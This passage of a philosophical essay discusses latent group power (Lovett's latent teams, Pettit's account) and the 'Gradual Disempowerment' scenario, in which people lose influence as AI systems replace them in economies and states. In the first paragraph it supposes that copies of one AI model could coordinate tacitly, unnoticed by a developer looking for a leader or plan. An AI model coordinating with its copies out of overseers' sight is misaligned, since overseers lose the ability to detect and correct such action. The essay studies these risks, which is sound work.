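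A loose group can have power before it has any such procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of diners in an expensive restaurant who see a homeless man come in to use the toilet. They have made no plan, but any of them who tried to throw him out could count on the others' support. The philosopher Frank Lovett calls such a group a latent team. The encyclopedia contrasts the diners with students in a lecture, who could drive out the professor if they all rose at once, but each of whom has good reason to expect the others to stay seated. Many copies of one AI model might form a latent team more easily than people do, because each copy could predict the others' responses fairly well from its own. A developer who looked only for a leader or a shared plan would miss such a team.

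### Losing influence when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

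The changes can reinforce one another. Suppose a government begins to collect most of its revenue from companies that run AI systems and employ few people. It then depends less on its citizens' work and more on those companies' success. The companies can use some of their profits to influence the law, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more workers. At every step, each firm and ministry may be acting sensibly by its own standards.

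None of these organisations needs to be trying to disempower anyone. A firm that replaces its accountants exercises power over them, but not over humanity. The economy as a whole has no procedure for choosing between futures, so it would not be a group agent on Pettit's account. The influence people lose does not have to pass to anyone else. A government that no longer depends on its voters may be just as constrained as before, because it now has to keep up with other governments that use AI.

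This looks like the best case for saying that a structure can have enormous effects without any agent exercising the corresponding power. But Pettit's distinction between having power and using it complicates the case. If governments could agree to slow the process down and choose not to, they have a power they are not using. If competition makes an agreement impossible, they don't have that power, and the structural explanation is more convincing. Whether they can agree depends on treaties, enforcement and what they would lose by holding back, and it could change over time.

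Some people would also keep more influence than others. Whoever owned the AI systems could still direct them and spend the profits, so the process might end in rule by a small group of owners, a familiar kind of domination. But owners can control the systems only as long as they understand them. An owner might leave every decision to AI systems because rivals who did so would otherwise outperform her. She might then keep the legal right to overrule the systems but seldom be able to tell when she should.
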